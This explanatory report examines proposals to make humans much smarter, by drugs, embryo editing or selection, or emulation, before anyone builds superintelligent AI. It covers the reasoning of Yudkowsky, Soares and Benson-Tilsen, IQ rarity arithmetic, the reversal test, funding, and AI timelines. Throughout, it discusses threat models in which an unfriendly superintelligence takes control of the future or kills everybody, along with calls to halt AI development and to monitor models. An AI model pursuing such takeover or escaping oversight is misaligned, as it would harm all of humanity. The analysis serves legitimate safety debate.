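# Making humans smarter as a route to friendly superintelligence, and whether drugs could do it without changing people's goals

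## The proposal and the terms it uses

Human intelligence augmentation is any method that makes people better at solving problems limited by thinking rather than by money or materials. Many writers call it "amplification" or "enhancement". Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) propose using it before anyone builds a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any present human in nearly all mental tasks. They expect somebody to build one, and they think nobody yet knows how to give such a machine good goals. In their view, smarter people would still want roughly what people want today, and could either build a friendly superintelligence, meaning one whose goals are good for humanity, or gradually become one themselves.

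This use of "friendly" comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who applied it to benevolent AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Researchers now speak more often of alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI pursue the goals its makers intend. An AI can be aligned without being friendly, for example if it faithfully serves a tyrant at everyone else's expense.

The proposal is appealing because people already have most of the goals that an engineer would have to put into a mind built from scratch. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned". This advantage lasts only if the method used to raise intelligence doesn't change those goals.

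### Two versions of the proposal

Yudkowsky and Soares would make a group of people one or two steps smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, and those people would then work out how to build a safe superintelligent machine. The researchers themselves would stay recognisably human, with the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. This report calls their proposal the researcher version.

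In the successor version, people themselves become the superintelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the best outcome he could imagine was one in which humans "would become their own successors". Hybrid versions enhance humans alongside AI. For example, Cortese's *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* proposes raising the intelligence of biological humans between successive iterations of a self-improving AI, so that neither side pulls far ahead.

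These versions differ greatly in how stable human goals have to be. If each round of augmentation carried an independent 1 percent risk of corrupting a person's goals (an invented figure), the original goals would have a 98 percent chance of surviving two rounds and a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred. Checking an augmented person also gets harder as the augmentation increases. Colleagues can argue with a researcher somewhat cleverer than they are, compare her work with that of others and remove her from the project, but none of this works well on a mind millions of times larger than theirs. Vinge himself wondered what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with the person it used to be.

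The researcher version, though, works only if the new researchers solve the alignment problem, and they may fail.

### Intelligence, IQ and rarity

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. General intelligence is the common factor behind this pattern. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* describes the traditional view that it is an innate ability underlying all of a person's complex reasoning. IQ tests estimate general intelligence. Scores are scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points, which puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115.

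If scores follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve even at the extremes, higher scores quickly become much rarer. The last column below assumes a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Standard deviations above the mean | IQ | Share of people at or above | Expected number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 115 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| +2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 190 million |
| +3 | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
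| +4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 |
| +5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| +6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| +7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

People at +4 are about 43 times rarer than people at +3, and people at +7 are about 770 times rarer than people at +6. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen set a target of many people at +7. The curve predicts that probably nobody alive now is at that level.

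The bottom rows need some caution because an IQ score records a person's rank in a reference population, and no test-maker can calibrate a test on a trillion people. "+7" therefore specifies how rare an ability would be, but not how much better a person with it would be at philosophy or engineering. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, but a measurable and sufficient one.

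Trials of drugs and training usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups, measured in standard deviations. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so if the treated group averages 103 and the untreated group 100, the effect size is 3/15, or 0.2. Any one test reflects general intelligence only in part, so an effect size of 0.2 on a single memory test does not mean that a drug raised IQ by three points.

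Weak augmentation means a gain of a few IQ points or less. Strong augmentation means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 points or more, enough to turn an average person into a genius, or an existing genius into somebody without precedent. There is a respectable argument for weak augmentation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in the nootropics entry on LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI risk, imagined a safe drug that improved all-round cognitive performance by 1 percent. Nobody would notice the gain in one person, but across 10 million scientists it would equal adding about 100,000 scientists.

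Weak intelligence amplification would not produce a scientist better than all the existing ones. If every person on Earth gained three IQ points, the number above 145 would nearly double, from 11 million to 21 million, while the expected number above 205 would rise from 0.01 to 0.04. That would be very good for ordinary science, but would help little if, as Benson-Tilsen believes, the problem is beyond the ability of everyone now alive. A companion essay, *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, adds that the hard part is having good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all, and that a method with such support can probably be developed into a strong one.

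### Being more alert, knowing more, being more intelligent

A person can score higher on a test without becoming more intelligent in general. Coffee brings a tired person back towards her usual performance, and a statistics course lets her solve problems she could not solve last year, but neither necessarily helps her with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle when she is well rested. A gain in general intelligence should show up in rested people, across many different kinds of tests that they have not practised.

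In *Smart Policy* (2009), Bostrom and Rebecca Roache made a related distinction between narrow and broad gains. They reported that biomedical methods typically improved performance on some laboratory task by 10 to 20 percent, while memory tricks could improve performance on a specific memorisation task by more than 1,000 percent. (Neither figure converts into IQ points, since the IQ scale has no true zero.) The larger gain matters less for the proposal, because learning to recite long strings of digits does not make someone reason better. The same problem applies to a 2011 survey of 46 methods, published in Anders's *Intelligence Amplification Map* (2021). The survey was shallow by its own account, and the only methods it found promising were four memory techniques.

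### Goals, beliefs and motivation

A goal, called a "goal function" in older texts on AI, is something a person wants for its own sake. Beliefs are what the person takes to be true, and motivation is what drives them to act at a given moment. For example, a doctor might want her patients to live. If she reads a new trial and switches treatments, her beliefs have changed. If she is exhausted and skips the evening round, her motivation has dropped. Her goal has changed only if she stops caring whether her patients live.

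Value drift is a change in goals that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. A doctor's values have drifted if she stops caring about her patients, but not if she loses a grudge she was ashamed of. An observer sees only changed behaviour in both cases, so it is hard to tell what a drug has done to someone who starts working longer hours.

### The methods

Proposals for augmentation fall into a handful of families.

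- Drugs: a nootropic is a drug or supplement that a healthy person takes to think better, such as caffeine, the wakefulness drug modafinil or the attention-disorder drug Ritalin.
- Gene editing rewrites DNA, either in the brain cells of an adult or at the very start of life, when the change reaches every cell.
- Embryo selection lets parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose among embryos by polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from many genetic variants, each of small effect.
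- Implants use electrodes to connect a brain to a computer, to another brain or to distant parts of itself.
- Brain emulation would scan a brain and run a simulation of it on a computer, where programmers could speed it up, copy it and alter it.
- Training and tools include everything from the practice of mathematical proof to the search engine.

Benson-Tilsen reviews nearly all of these and favors editing or selecting genes before birth. He dismisses nootropics in one word, "weaksauce". But drugs have practical advantages. They already exist, and they act within hours, whereas a child with an edited genome has to grow up before she can help. An adult can also consent to taking a drug and later stop.

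### From Ashby to the embryo companies

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), who thought improving people was the wrong approach. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he observed that tests found few people with IQs over 150 and none over 200, and concluded that looking for a new Archimedes would achieve little. The Romans might have tried to breed stronger slaves, he wrote, but the real advance came from the steam engine. He reasoned that a modern workman commanded a thousand horsepower with muscles that supplied a tenth of one, and that an amplifier of the same ratio would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million. That figure is only rhetorical, because IQ scores record how people rank against each other.

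Ashby took intelligence to be appropriate selection, because random processes can generate every possible answer and the hard part is rejecting the wrong ones. In his example, a man chooses between two plumbers, a selection of one bit, and a secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 others, a selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). The man's small selection leads to a much larger one. Ashby wanted a machine to do the secretary's job, which makes his amplifier a precursor of AI more than of smart drugs.

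Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, borrowed the term in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) and said that it implied no attempt to raise native intelligence. He treated the thinker as a system of a human, artifacts, language, methods and training. To show how much the artifacts matter, his group tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slower and less precise. Engelbart mentioned in passing that some research settings might allow "the use of special drugs". Engineers have mostly kept his meaning. IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification* defines the term as the use of information technology to extend human thinking and does not mention changing the brain.

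Vinge connected the idea to superintelligence. He thought amplification was a much easier route to it than pure AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Most of his examples were networks and interfaces like Engelbart's, though he also discussed links into the brain and experiments on animal embryos. He had hoped to find that this route was safer, but admitted that he had not. Evolution has left people with a deadly attitude to competition, and Vinge suspected that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". This is the oldest objection to the claim that humans are pre-aligned, and it concerns the goals people have before any drug or genetic change.

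During the 2000s and early 2010s the argument moved to online forums. Some participants suspected that building a friendly AI might take a team of people with IQs of 200, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unfriendly one by trial and error. Others replied that smarter people would speed up the dangerous research too.

Alarm about AI was one of two reasons the question came back in 2025 and 2026. In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, declined to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Benson-Tilsen had spent seven years at MIRI. According to Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026), he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem, and in late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to argue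 for editing the genes of embryos.

The other reason is that the genetic methods have begun to attract customers and investors. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that about 100 people attended the project's meeting in Berkeley in June 2025. By then, three start-ups were considering embryo editing for human pregnancies, though one has since closed. Embryo selection is already on sale. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* described a company whose model projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, though outside organisations dispute the accuracy of that figure.

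Drugs, gene editing and brain emulation are very different technologies, but under the proposal each is judged by how much it adds to general intelligence and what else it changes in the person. Doing well on one measure doesn't mean a method will do well on the other. Benson-Tilsen wants gains large enough to reach +7 but calls going further an unnecessary risk. He warns that emulation, where software could keep improving a mind without the limits of a skull, carries a much higher risk of value drift than the other methods on his list.

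## The case for making people smarter before building superintelligent AI

### The gap between two thresholds

Building a superintelligence takes some minimum level of intelligence. Building a friendly one takes at least as much, because a team that could do that could also build one without giving it good goals. In 2011 a contributor to online discussions of AI risk wrote that it would be surprising if the two minimums were equal. There is probably a gap between them, where people are clever enough to build a superintelligence but not clever enough to make it friendly. The writer suspected that humanity had just about reached that gap.

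If making an AI friendly takes more ability than building one, the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI first is highest among builders of intermediate ability. Less able builders produce nothing, while those of very high ability get the goals right. Unlimited money would not solve the problem for a team in the middle. The writer therefore favored delaying serious work on AI to allow time to produce many people of von Neumann's ability by cloning or embryo selection, or else to try drugs, brain surgery or brain emulation.

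Failure would also be milder under this plan. A failed attempt at friendly AI could leave the future under the control of a machine whose goals have nothing to do with people, whereas failed augmentation might produce clever people with distorted values. Because those people started out human, human values would still partly shape what followed. How reassuring this is depends on which human values survive, as Vinge's remark about fang and talon suggests.

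The writer gave a reason for believing that the gap exists, but offered only a personal feeling that humanity is inside it, and conceded that nobody had good formal tools for settling such questions. The writer also treated intelligence as the only limit. A slower team might do in a century what a brilliant team couldn't do in five years, so the higher threshold depends partly on how much time there is.

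### Researchers who can tell when they are wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to place today's researchers below the higher threshold. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they call the alignment problem solvable in principle, but think a present-day researcher's belief that she has solved it is poor evidence that she has. They compare such researchers to alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves even though knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel quite different from merely thinking one knows.

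In most fields people can tolerate this weakness. An engineer who is right half the time when she feels sure of a design can still build good bridges, because models and load tests reveal the bad designs before anyone drives over the bridges. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first superintelligence can't be tested this way, since a badly made one would kill everybody. If they are right, an engineer with the same record who felt sure of its design would have a 50% chance of being wrong and no safe way to find out.

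Many AI researchers hope AI systems will solve alignment for them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve what the best humans cannot would already be smart enough to be dangerous. They also argue that nobody could train it on correct answers or check its proposals, because nobody has the answers. They would rather get help from augmented humans, whom they think people have better reason to trust.

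Yudkowsky and Soares base this trust on the claim that humans come "pre-aligned". They think the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motivations as everyone else. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to scientists and funders on the book's website, adds that some very smart people are very altruistic, and that observers have some chance of telling the kind ones from the slightly sociopathic ones. The argument therefore depends only on the organisers being able to find some smart people who are good, and on augmentation leaving them that way. Yudkowsky and Soares assert both without citing studies.

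In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising or looking only for evidence that suited them. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. At the far end of enhancement, people's ideas would work whenever they expected them to. Yudkowsky and Soares point to general relativity as a sign that something like this is possible, because Einstein found the right theory from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made the effect obvious.

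The example supports only part of the claim, because it shows that a very able person can learn a great deal from little data, which is a different skill from recognizing when one's own theory is wrong. Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people smarter than Einstein, but they would then be extrapolating beyond every known case to conclude that higher intelligence brings better self-knowledge.

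Yudkowsky and Soares call the enhancement they want "modest". It is modest compared with the successor version, but it is still strong augmentation. They also say the people should start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in an institution with well-designed incentives, partly because of the danger of a power grab. A large number of them would need years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares would first halt the race to build superintelligence.

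Even then, they describe the plan as very uncertain, and as the most promising of several that deserve funding. *Enhancing Human Minds* suggests that the plan could pay off even if alignment isn't solved. Smarter people might design better treaties, professional rules and social norms, which are also hard to get right.

### Why seven standard deviations

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen argues that safe AI depends on philosophical problems that people now alive cannot solve in the few decades available. He therefore sets his target at +7 standard deviations, the first level at which the normal curve predicts there is probably nobody. This may be close to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. If von Neumann's IQ was around 180, a common guess, one or two further steps of 15 points would give 195 to 210, and +7 corresponds to 205.

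The rarity of an ability doesn't show how hard the alignment problem is. A hundred people at +5 might be able to solve it, or it might be too hard even for people at +9. Benson-Tilsen assumes that solving it takes slightly more ability than any human now has, and he presents his larger claim, that making people smarter is "the only way forward for humanity", as his conviction. He was later more cautious, writing in the comments on *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), a guide for people seeking research grants, that more brainpower would give a relatively better chance of solving alignment, "though maybe not a high chance".

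He also believes that intelligence has increasing returns. In *Why not develop weak human intelligence amplification?* he says that raising someone's IQ from 130 to 160 benefits the world much more than raising it from 100 to 130, though he marks the claim "citation needed". If instead every IQ point is worth the same, a small gain for a billion people does more good than a large gain for a thousand.

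His arithmetic on the top of the distribution doesn't depend on that claim. Suppose a random tenth of humanity (820 million people) used a method that added half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points. Users who had been above 152.5 would now be above 160, and on the IQ curve about seven times as many people are above 152.5 as above 160. The world total above 160 would rise about 1.6-fold, from 260,000 to roughly 425,000. By the same curve, a method that added 50 points could produce as many extra people above 160 with about 650,000 users. So a strong method needs far fewer users, if somebody can make one. Benson-Tilsen says that no existing method realistically adds even half a standard deviation on average, though embryo selection comes close.

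### The reversal test

Many people expect augmentation to do more harm than good, even if the method is medically safe. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) suspected that some of this opposition comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cited a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred the combination they already had, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service of the other group. Similarly, 58.3 percent of the customers with unreliable service preferred to keep it, and only 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service at the higher price.

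Bostrom and Ord test for this bias by reversing the proposal. They ask someone who thinks raising human intelligence would have bad consequences whether lowering it would have good ones. Most people will say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. Such peaks are rare along any wide range of values, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one, and anyone who believes it is should explain why.

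The two philosophers considered four possible reasons and thought that all of them failed for intelligence.

- Evolution may already have found the best level. They answered that it did so for a different environment, in which food was scarce and a large head made birth deadly, and that evolution favors reproduction over happiness in any case.
- The change itself may be too costly, as when a country switches to metric units. They answered that society would pay such costs once, while the benefits would be permanent.
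- The consequences may be too uncertain. They answered that surprises can be good as well as bad. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or medicine.
- A radical change might replace a person with somebody else, which could be bad for the original person. They compared this with childhood, since children change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks that growing up harms them.

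They also made up a story to separate the drawbacks of change from the value of the result. A poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone is about to become smarter than they were before the poison. It would be absurd to pour in more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had been augmented without any poison, so anyone who would let the poison fade should also accept augmentation.

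Bostrom and Ord asked about consequences in general. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen applies their test to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanently ruined future. His "three-line proof" is that making people less smart would not lower the risk, and the present level of intelligence is very unlikely to be the best one for keeping the risk low, so raising intelligence would probably lower it. He immediately adds that this is not actually a proof.

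The reversal test supports very large increases in intelligence less strongly than it seems to. Bostrom and Ord noted that its results are less definite for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak, beyond which further increases make things worse. Even if a gain of three IQ points would be good, a jump to seven standard deviations above the mean could overshoot the peak.

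The first line also fits badly with the threshold argument. If humanity is only just clever enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, a slightly duller humanity could not build one and would face less risk from AI. That is no reason to want a duller humanity, which would cope worse with pandemics and much else. But the reversal test challenges only people who think that both more and less intelligence would be bad, so someone who believes that less intelligence would reduce the danger from AI does not have to explain why the current level happens to be best.

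### Why more thinking might favor safety

Benson-Tilsen's better argument, in the same essay, is that good outcomes are usually more specific than bad ones, so achieving them takes more understanding. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. He thinks a destructive superintelligence is likewise much easier to make than a beneficial one.

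Extra intelligence should help people trying to build a safe superintelligence more than people who just want a powerful AI, partly because the safe project can't rely on trial and error. Its builders get one attempt, so they have to understand the problem in advance. People who just want a powerful AI can build one, see where it falls short and try again, which spares them much of that thinking.

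That asymmetry is real, but it may not be large enough for friendly superintelligence to arrive first. Suppose an unfriendly superintelligence is 10 ideas away and a friendly one is 100 away, and researchers on each project have 10 ideas a year. The unfriendly one arrives in one year and the friendly one in ten. If augmentation doubles both rates, they arrive in six months and five years, so the unfriendly one still comes first. Augmentation changes the order here only if it speeds up the safe project more than ten times as much as the dangerous one, or if somebody stops the dangerous project. Benson-Tilsen accepts the second condition and calls a pause the top priority.

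He also assumes that the world is short of ideas. As evidence he lists unsolved problems, including aligned AI, a cure for cancer, and a way of persuading nearly everyone not to build dangerous AI for a century. In 2026, in *New cause area*, he put the proposal to the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. One reader replied that failure to carry out existing ideas may hold the world back more, in which case raising average intelligence would matter more than creating geniuses. Benson-Tilsen answered that both problems probably exist.

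His argument from abundance starts from the possible benefits people cite to justify building superhuman AI, such as cures, cheap energy and longer lives. If millions of human geniuses were already delivering these things, he reasons, fewer people would want to take the risk, and those who did would find it harder to defend in public. A richer society would also have more resources to watch AI developers and negotiate treaties. He supports this with the centuries-long trend towards better health, more leisure and less war, which he thinks material wealth may have caused. But the richest societies in history are the ones building advanced AI, and abundance would do little to deter people who want AI to beat a rival.

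Benson-Tilsen also argues that because most people don't want anyone to build a dangerous AI, a technology that empowers everyone would help the majority restrain the few who would build one. He says this requires wide access, because a small group with sole use of the technology could escape restraint. He expects smarter AI researchers to see the danger sooner, just as someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by an epidemic's first thousand cases. Researchers who carried on might become discouraged if many people who were obviously smarter and better informed told them to stop. He grants that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them.

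One common objection is that many of the new geniuses would join the effort to build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen calls this objection valid, but answers that a society that steers its cleverest people into such work has a deep fault, and that repairing it will take brainpower. This is true, but it leaves open whether society would repair the fault before dangerous AI caused harm.

In *New cause area*, he guesses that having strong augmentation in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by about one percentage point, even if AI is likely to come within 15 years. The guess depends on a pause in AI development long enough for the children to grow up.

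### Who backs the proposal

Active support comes from a small circle. The first reason Benson-Tilsen gives for augmentation in *HIA and X-risk part 1* is that Yudkowsky, whom he considers the best thinker on the subject, recommends it. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares list several of Benson-Tilsen's articles as reading for interested scientists, and offer to put researchers, funders and policymakers in touch with one another. Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, lists Benson-Tilsen's plan to speed up human genetic engineering "to make lots of geniuses".

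The wider effective altruism movement has been less enthusiastic. Some readers of *New cause area* wanted the movement to condemn anything close to eugenics, and one said they were tired of repeating this every six months. Another reader thought that augmentation might deserve some money as a hedge, but that direct work on AI alignment should come first. A third said that a charity that reduces lead exposure raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would be fantastic if true, but that lead can be removed only once and that he mainly wants more people at the very top of the intelligence range.

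The largest sum on offer is the $2 million to $4 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) budgeted for a grant round on "human self-enhancement and empowerment". That is about a tenth of what the fund planned to distribute in 2026, and the same as it set aside for climate change and for animal welfare. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. He has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the fund, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). Soares evaluated applications for the fund in 2025 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025), and Benson-Tilsen is one of several people evaluating them for the new round.

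Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, the fund presents augmentation as a way for people "to keep pace with AI", economically and ecologically, so that machines don't replace the human species. That goal is harder to reach than having smarter researchers solve one problem while AI development stands still, because people would have to keep improving for as long as the machines do.

Benson-Tilsen's guide to the round, which gives only his own views, suggests that little of this money will go to the kind of drugs people take now. He has little interest in projects whose best plausible result is a small gain, unless that gain is fairly likely and makes people better at solving hard problems. Staying awake longer, feeling better or losing brain fog would not count. He would consider research on returning adult brain cells to a more childlike state, though he fears that it could damage existing memories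 and skills or cause mental illness. He would also like someone to develop tests that can detect a true rise in intelligence.

Applications closed on July 8, 2026, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November. No list of grants had appeared by early December.

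## The case that AI will arrive first or is the better route

### Building a 747 instead of inflating a bird

Yudkowsky now wants to make people smarter first, but he used to favor AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had considered both routes at the start of his career and chosen AI, mainly because he didn't expect any method of pushing people beyond the human range to arrive soon enough to matter.

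He made the argument with an extreme case, in which engineers scan a person's brain into a computer neuron by neuron and then upgrade the copy. A faithful copy has to include every biological detail that affects thinking, so the computer needs far more processing power than the brain. A scanner that precise would already have given researchers years of detailed pictures of working neural circuits. Nobody could improve the copy without knowing how the parts of a brain produce intelligence. Anyone with that much computing power and knowledge could probably have built an AI already.

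Yudkowsky compared making humans smarter to enlarging a living bird to the size of a 747 and having it still fly. Building a 747 from scratch, like building AI, is hard but easier than that. Whoever enlarges the bird will still need to learn aerodynamics, even though starting with a bird seems to avoid it.

He thought brains would be especially hard to upgrade because they did not evolve to be modified. Each part works only within a narrow range of conditions, and just changing the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between brain cells, can trigger schizophrenia. The risk of insanity grows as changes take a brain further from its natural design, and an insane person much smarter than any normal human could endanger the world. Engineers could at least design an AI with safety margins from the start.

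Milder methods carry less risk, but he thought they would achieve nothing for this purpose. Caffeine might make some people slightly smarter, but it will not make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein, and the effort might be better spent finding someone who is already extremely smart. He also feared that regulators would forbid the experiments.

Yudkowsky was not very confident of all this, and said he might switch jobs if someone found an easier and safer way to augment people. But he opposed putting off work on friendly AI in the meantime, because waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than augmentation, while the work would do no harm if AI turned out to be much harder.

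Wei Dai, the computer engineer who argued in 2011 that friendly AI takes more ability to build than unfriendly AI, disputed the claim that working on friendly AI would do no harm. He argued that if unfriendly AI is about as hard as augmentation, and friendly AI is much harder, a friendly AI project would take money and talent from augmentation, and its discoveries would help other people build unfriendly AI. Later events give this objection some weight, since the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted to make AI safe, and their companies now lead in making it more capable.

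The chapter's prediction about timing has held up well, because AI has advanced enormously and nobody yet has a way to greatly increase human intelligence. Its comparison of safety has not held up well, because developers now train their models on huge amounts of data rather than designing them piece by piece, and they do not know how to build in the safety margins Yudkowsky had in mind.

The bird comparison also fits genetic methods less well than brain scans. Benson-Tilsen points out that researchers can learn which gene variants are associated with higher intelligence by studying people who already carry them, without a theory of how the brain works. Similarly, a breeder can produce larger eagles without knowing any aerodynamics. Breeding will never produce a 747, but the researcher version of the proposal needs only much smarter humans, the equivalent of very large eagles.

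### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

By 2022 Yudkowsky had given up on building friendly AI in time. On April 1 that year, according to TIME (2023), he announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0 percent. He then began urging people not to build such systems at all. In a 2023 interview he said that a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on human intelligence enhancement, which he called a "Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt.

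This reversal is smaller than it seems. Yudkowsky had come to think that nobody could make AI safe with current methods, but he had not become more hopeful about the speed of biology. In the same interview, he doubted that genetically engineered people would arrive in time. He still expects AI to come first unless somebody stops it, so his plan now begins with stopping it.

### When the first augmented researchers would be ready

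Suppose that in eight years, at the end of 2034, scientists have a safe way to greatly raise the intelligence of embryos. The first children would be born in late 2035 and turn 20 in late 2055, almost 29 years after the end of 2026.

They would then need training. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter cites a "ten-year rule" that nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart began composing at four but took another 13 years to compose outstanding symphonies. A child who started on the relevant mathematics at 12 might be ready at 22, in 2057. If her generation then took ten years to solve the alignment problem, they would finish in about 2067.

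AI companies work to much shorter schedules. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, almost seven years before the method in this example would exist. Companies often miss their targets, and an automated researcher is not yet a superintelligence, but it is meant to speed up the research that leads to one.

Even an older forecast with a later date for AI leaves too little time for augmented children to grow up. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. The first augmented children would be 11 or 12 that year.

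AI has also advanced a great deal since that survey. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote that the vast majority of people he met at the leading AI companies now write all their code through AI systems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was OpenAI's first public model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

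A drug or another treatment for adults would avoid the 20-year wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that adult methods would be ready much sooner. Nobody knows of a treatment that would make an adult much smarter, and each experiment might take months or years to show a result. He expects the work to take decades without a very large research programme.

### What a long shot is worth

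Benson-Tilsen accepts that embryo methods are almost useless if AI more capable than humans arrives within 15 years, but he said in 2026 that nobody should be sure it will.

Suppose such an AI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. The chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. If smarter people could end the danger in year 40 instead of year 50, they would prevent the harm from an AI that would have arrived in between. The probability that it would arrive in those ten years is (1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50.

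| Chance of arrival each year | Even odds of arrival within | Chance of no arrival after 29 years | Risk removed by succeeding in year 40 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 23% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 4.7% | 1.0 percentage point |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.15% | 0.01 percentage points |

The first two rows use Benson-Tilsen's rates, and the second row matches his estimate of a one-point gain. The third row shows how quickly the benefit disappears for someone who expects AI even sooner.

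The calculation assumes that AI would certainly be catastrophic and that the smarter researchers would certainly prevent the catastrophe. If they had only a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the one-point gain would shrink to 0.2 points.

However, assuming a constant yearly chance probably makes late arrivals look too unlikely. If AI more capable than humans has not arrived by 2045, that will be evidence that it is harder to build than people thought. Someone could be 90 percent sure that AI will arrive within ten years and spread the other 10 percent evenly over the following century. For that person, making humans smarter by year 40 instead of year 50 would also reduce the risk that AI arrives first by one percentage point.

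Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons for expecting a longer wait. He thinks current models got most of their abilities by absorbing what people had already worked out, and that faster coding does little for the most important kinds of research. The first reason has become harder to defend. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that no one had proved before, so there was no human proof for it to absorb.

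### The plan needs AI development to stop

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that augmentation would lose a race against unrestricted AI development. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they write that augmentation is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They don't expect augmented researchers to beat the AI industry to superintelligence in six years, so they call for a halt that would begin with shutting down the companies developing the most advanced AI.

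*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also rejects the Survival and Flourishing Fund's hope that people could keep up with AI by continually improving themselves. It compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T Ford. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before cars became fast.

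Yudkowsky and Soares don't think brain implants would change this. A screen already delivers information to the brain quickly, and the visual system is good at taking it in. To teach someone faster than reading does, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into the person's existing thoughts and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores those. Even if they found out, an AI might do the same thing ten thousand times faster.

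This is a strong objection to the successor version of the proposal. The researcher version does not require people to keep pace with AI, but it does require that superintelligent AI not arrive before the enhanced researchers have finished their work.

In the example above, they would have to wait about 40 years. OpenAI paused some model development in August 2026, partly to make sure it could monitor its models, according to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026). It released a more capable model the following month. Limiting developers' computing power would not be enough to halt progress for decades because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023, better algorithms would keep making AI more capable on the same hardware. Governments would also have to restrict research.

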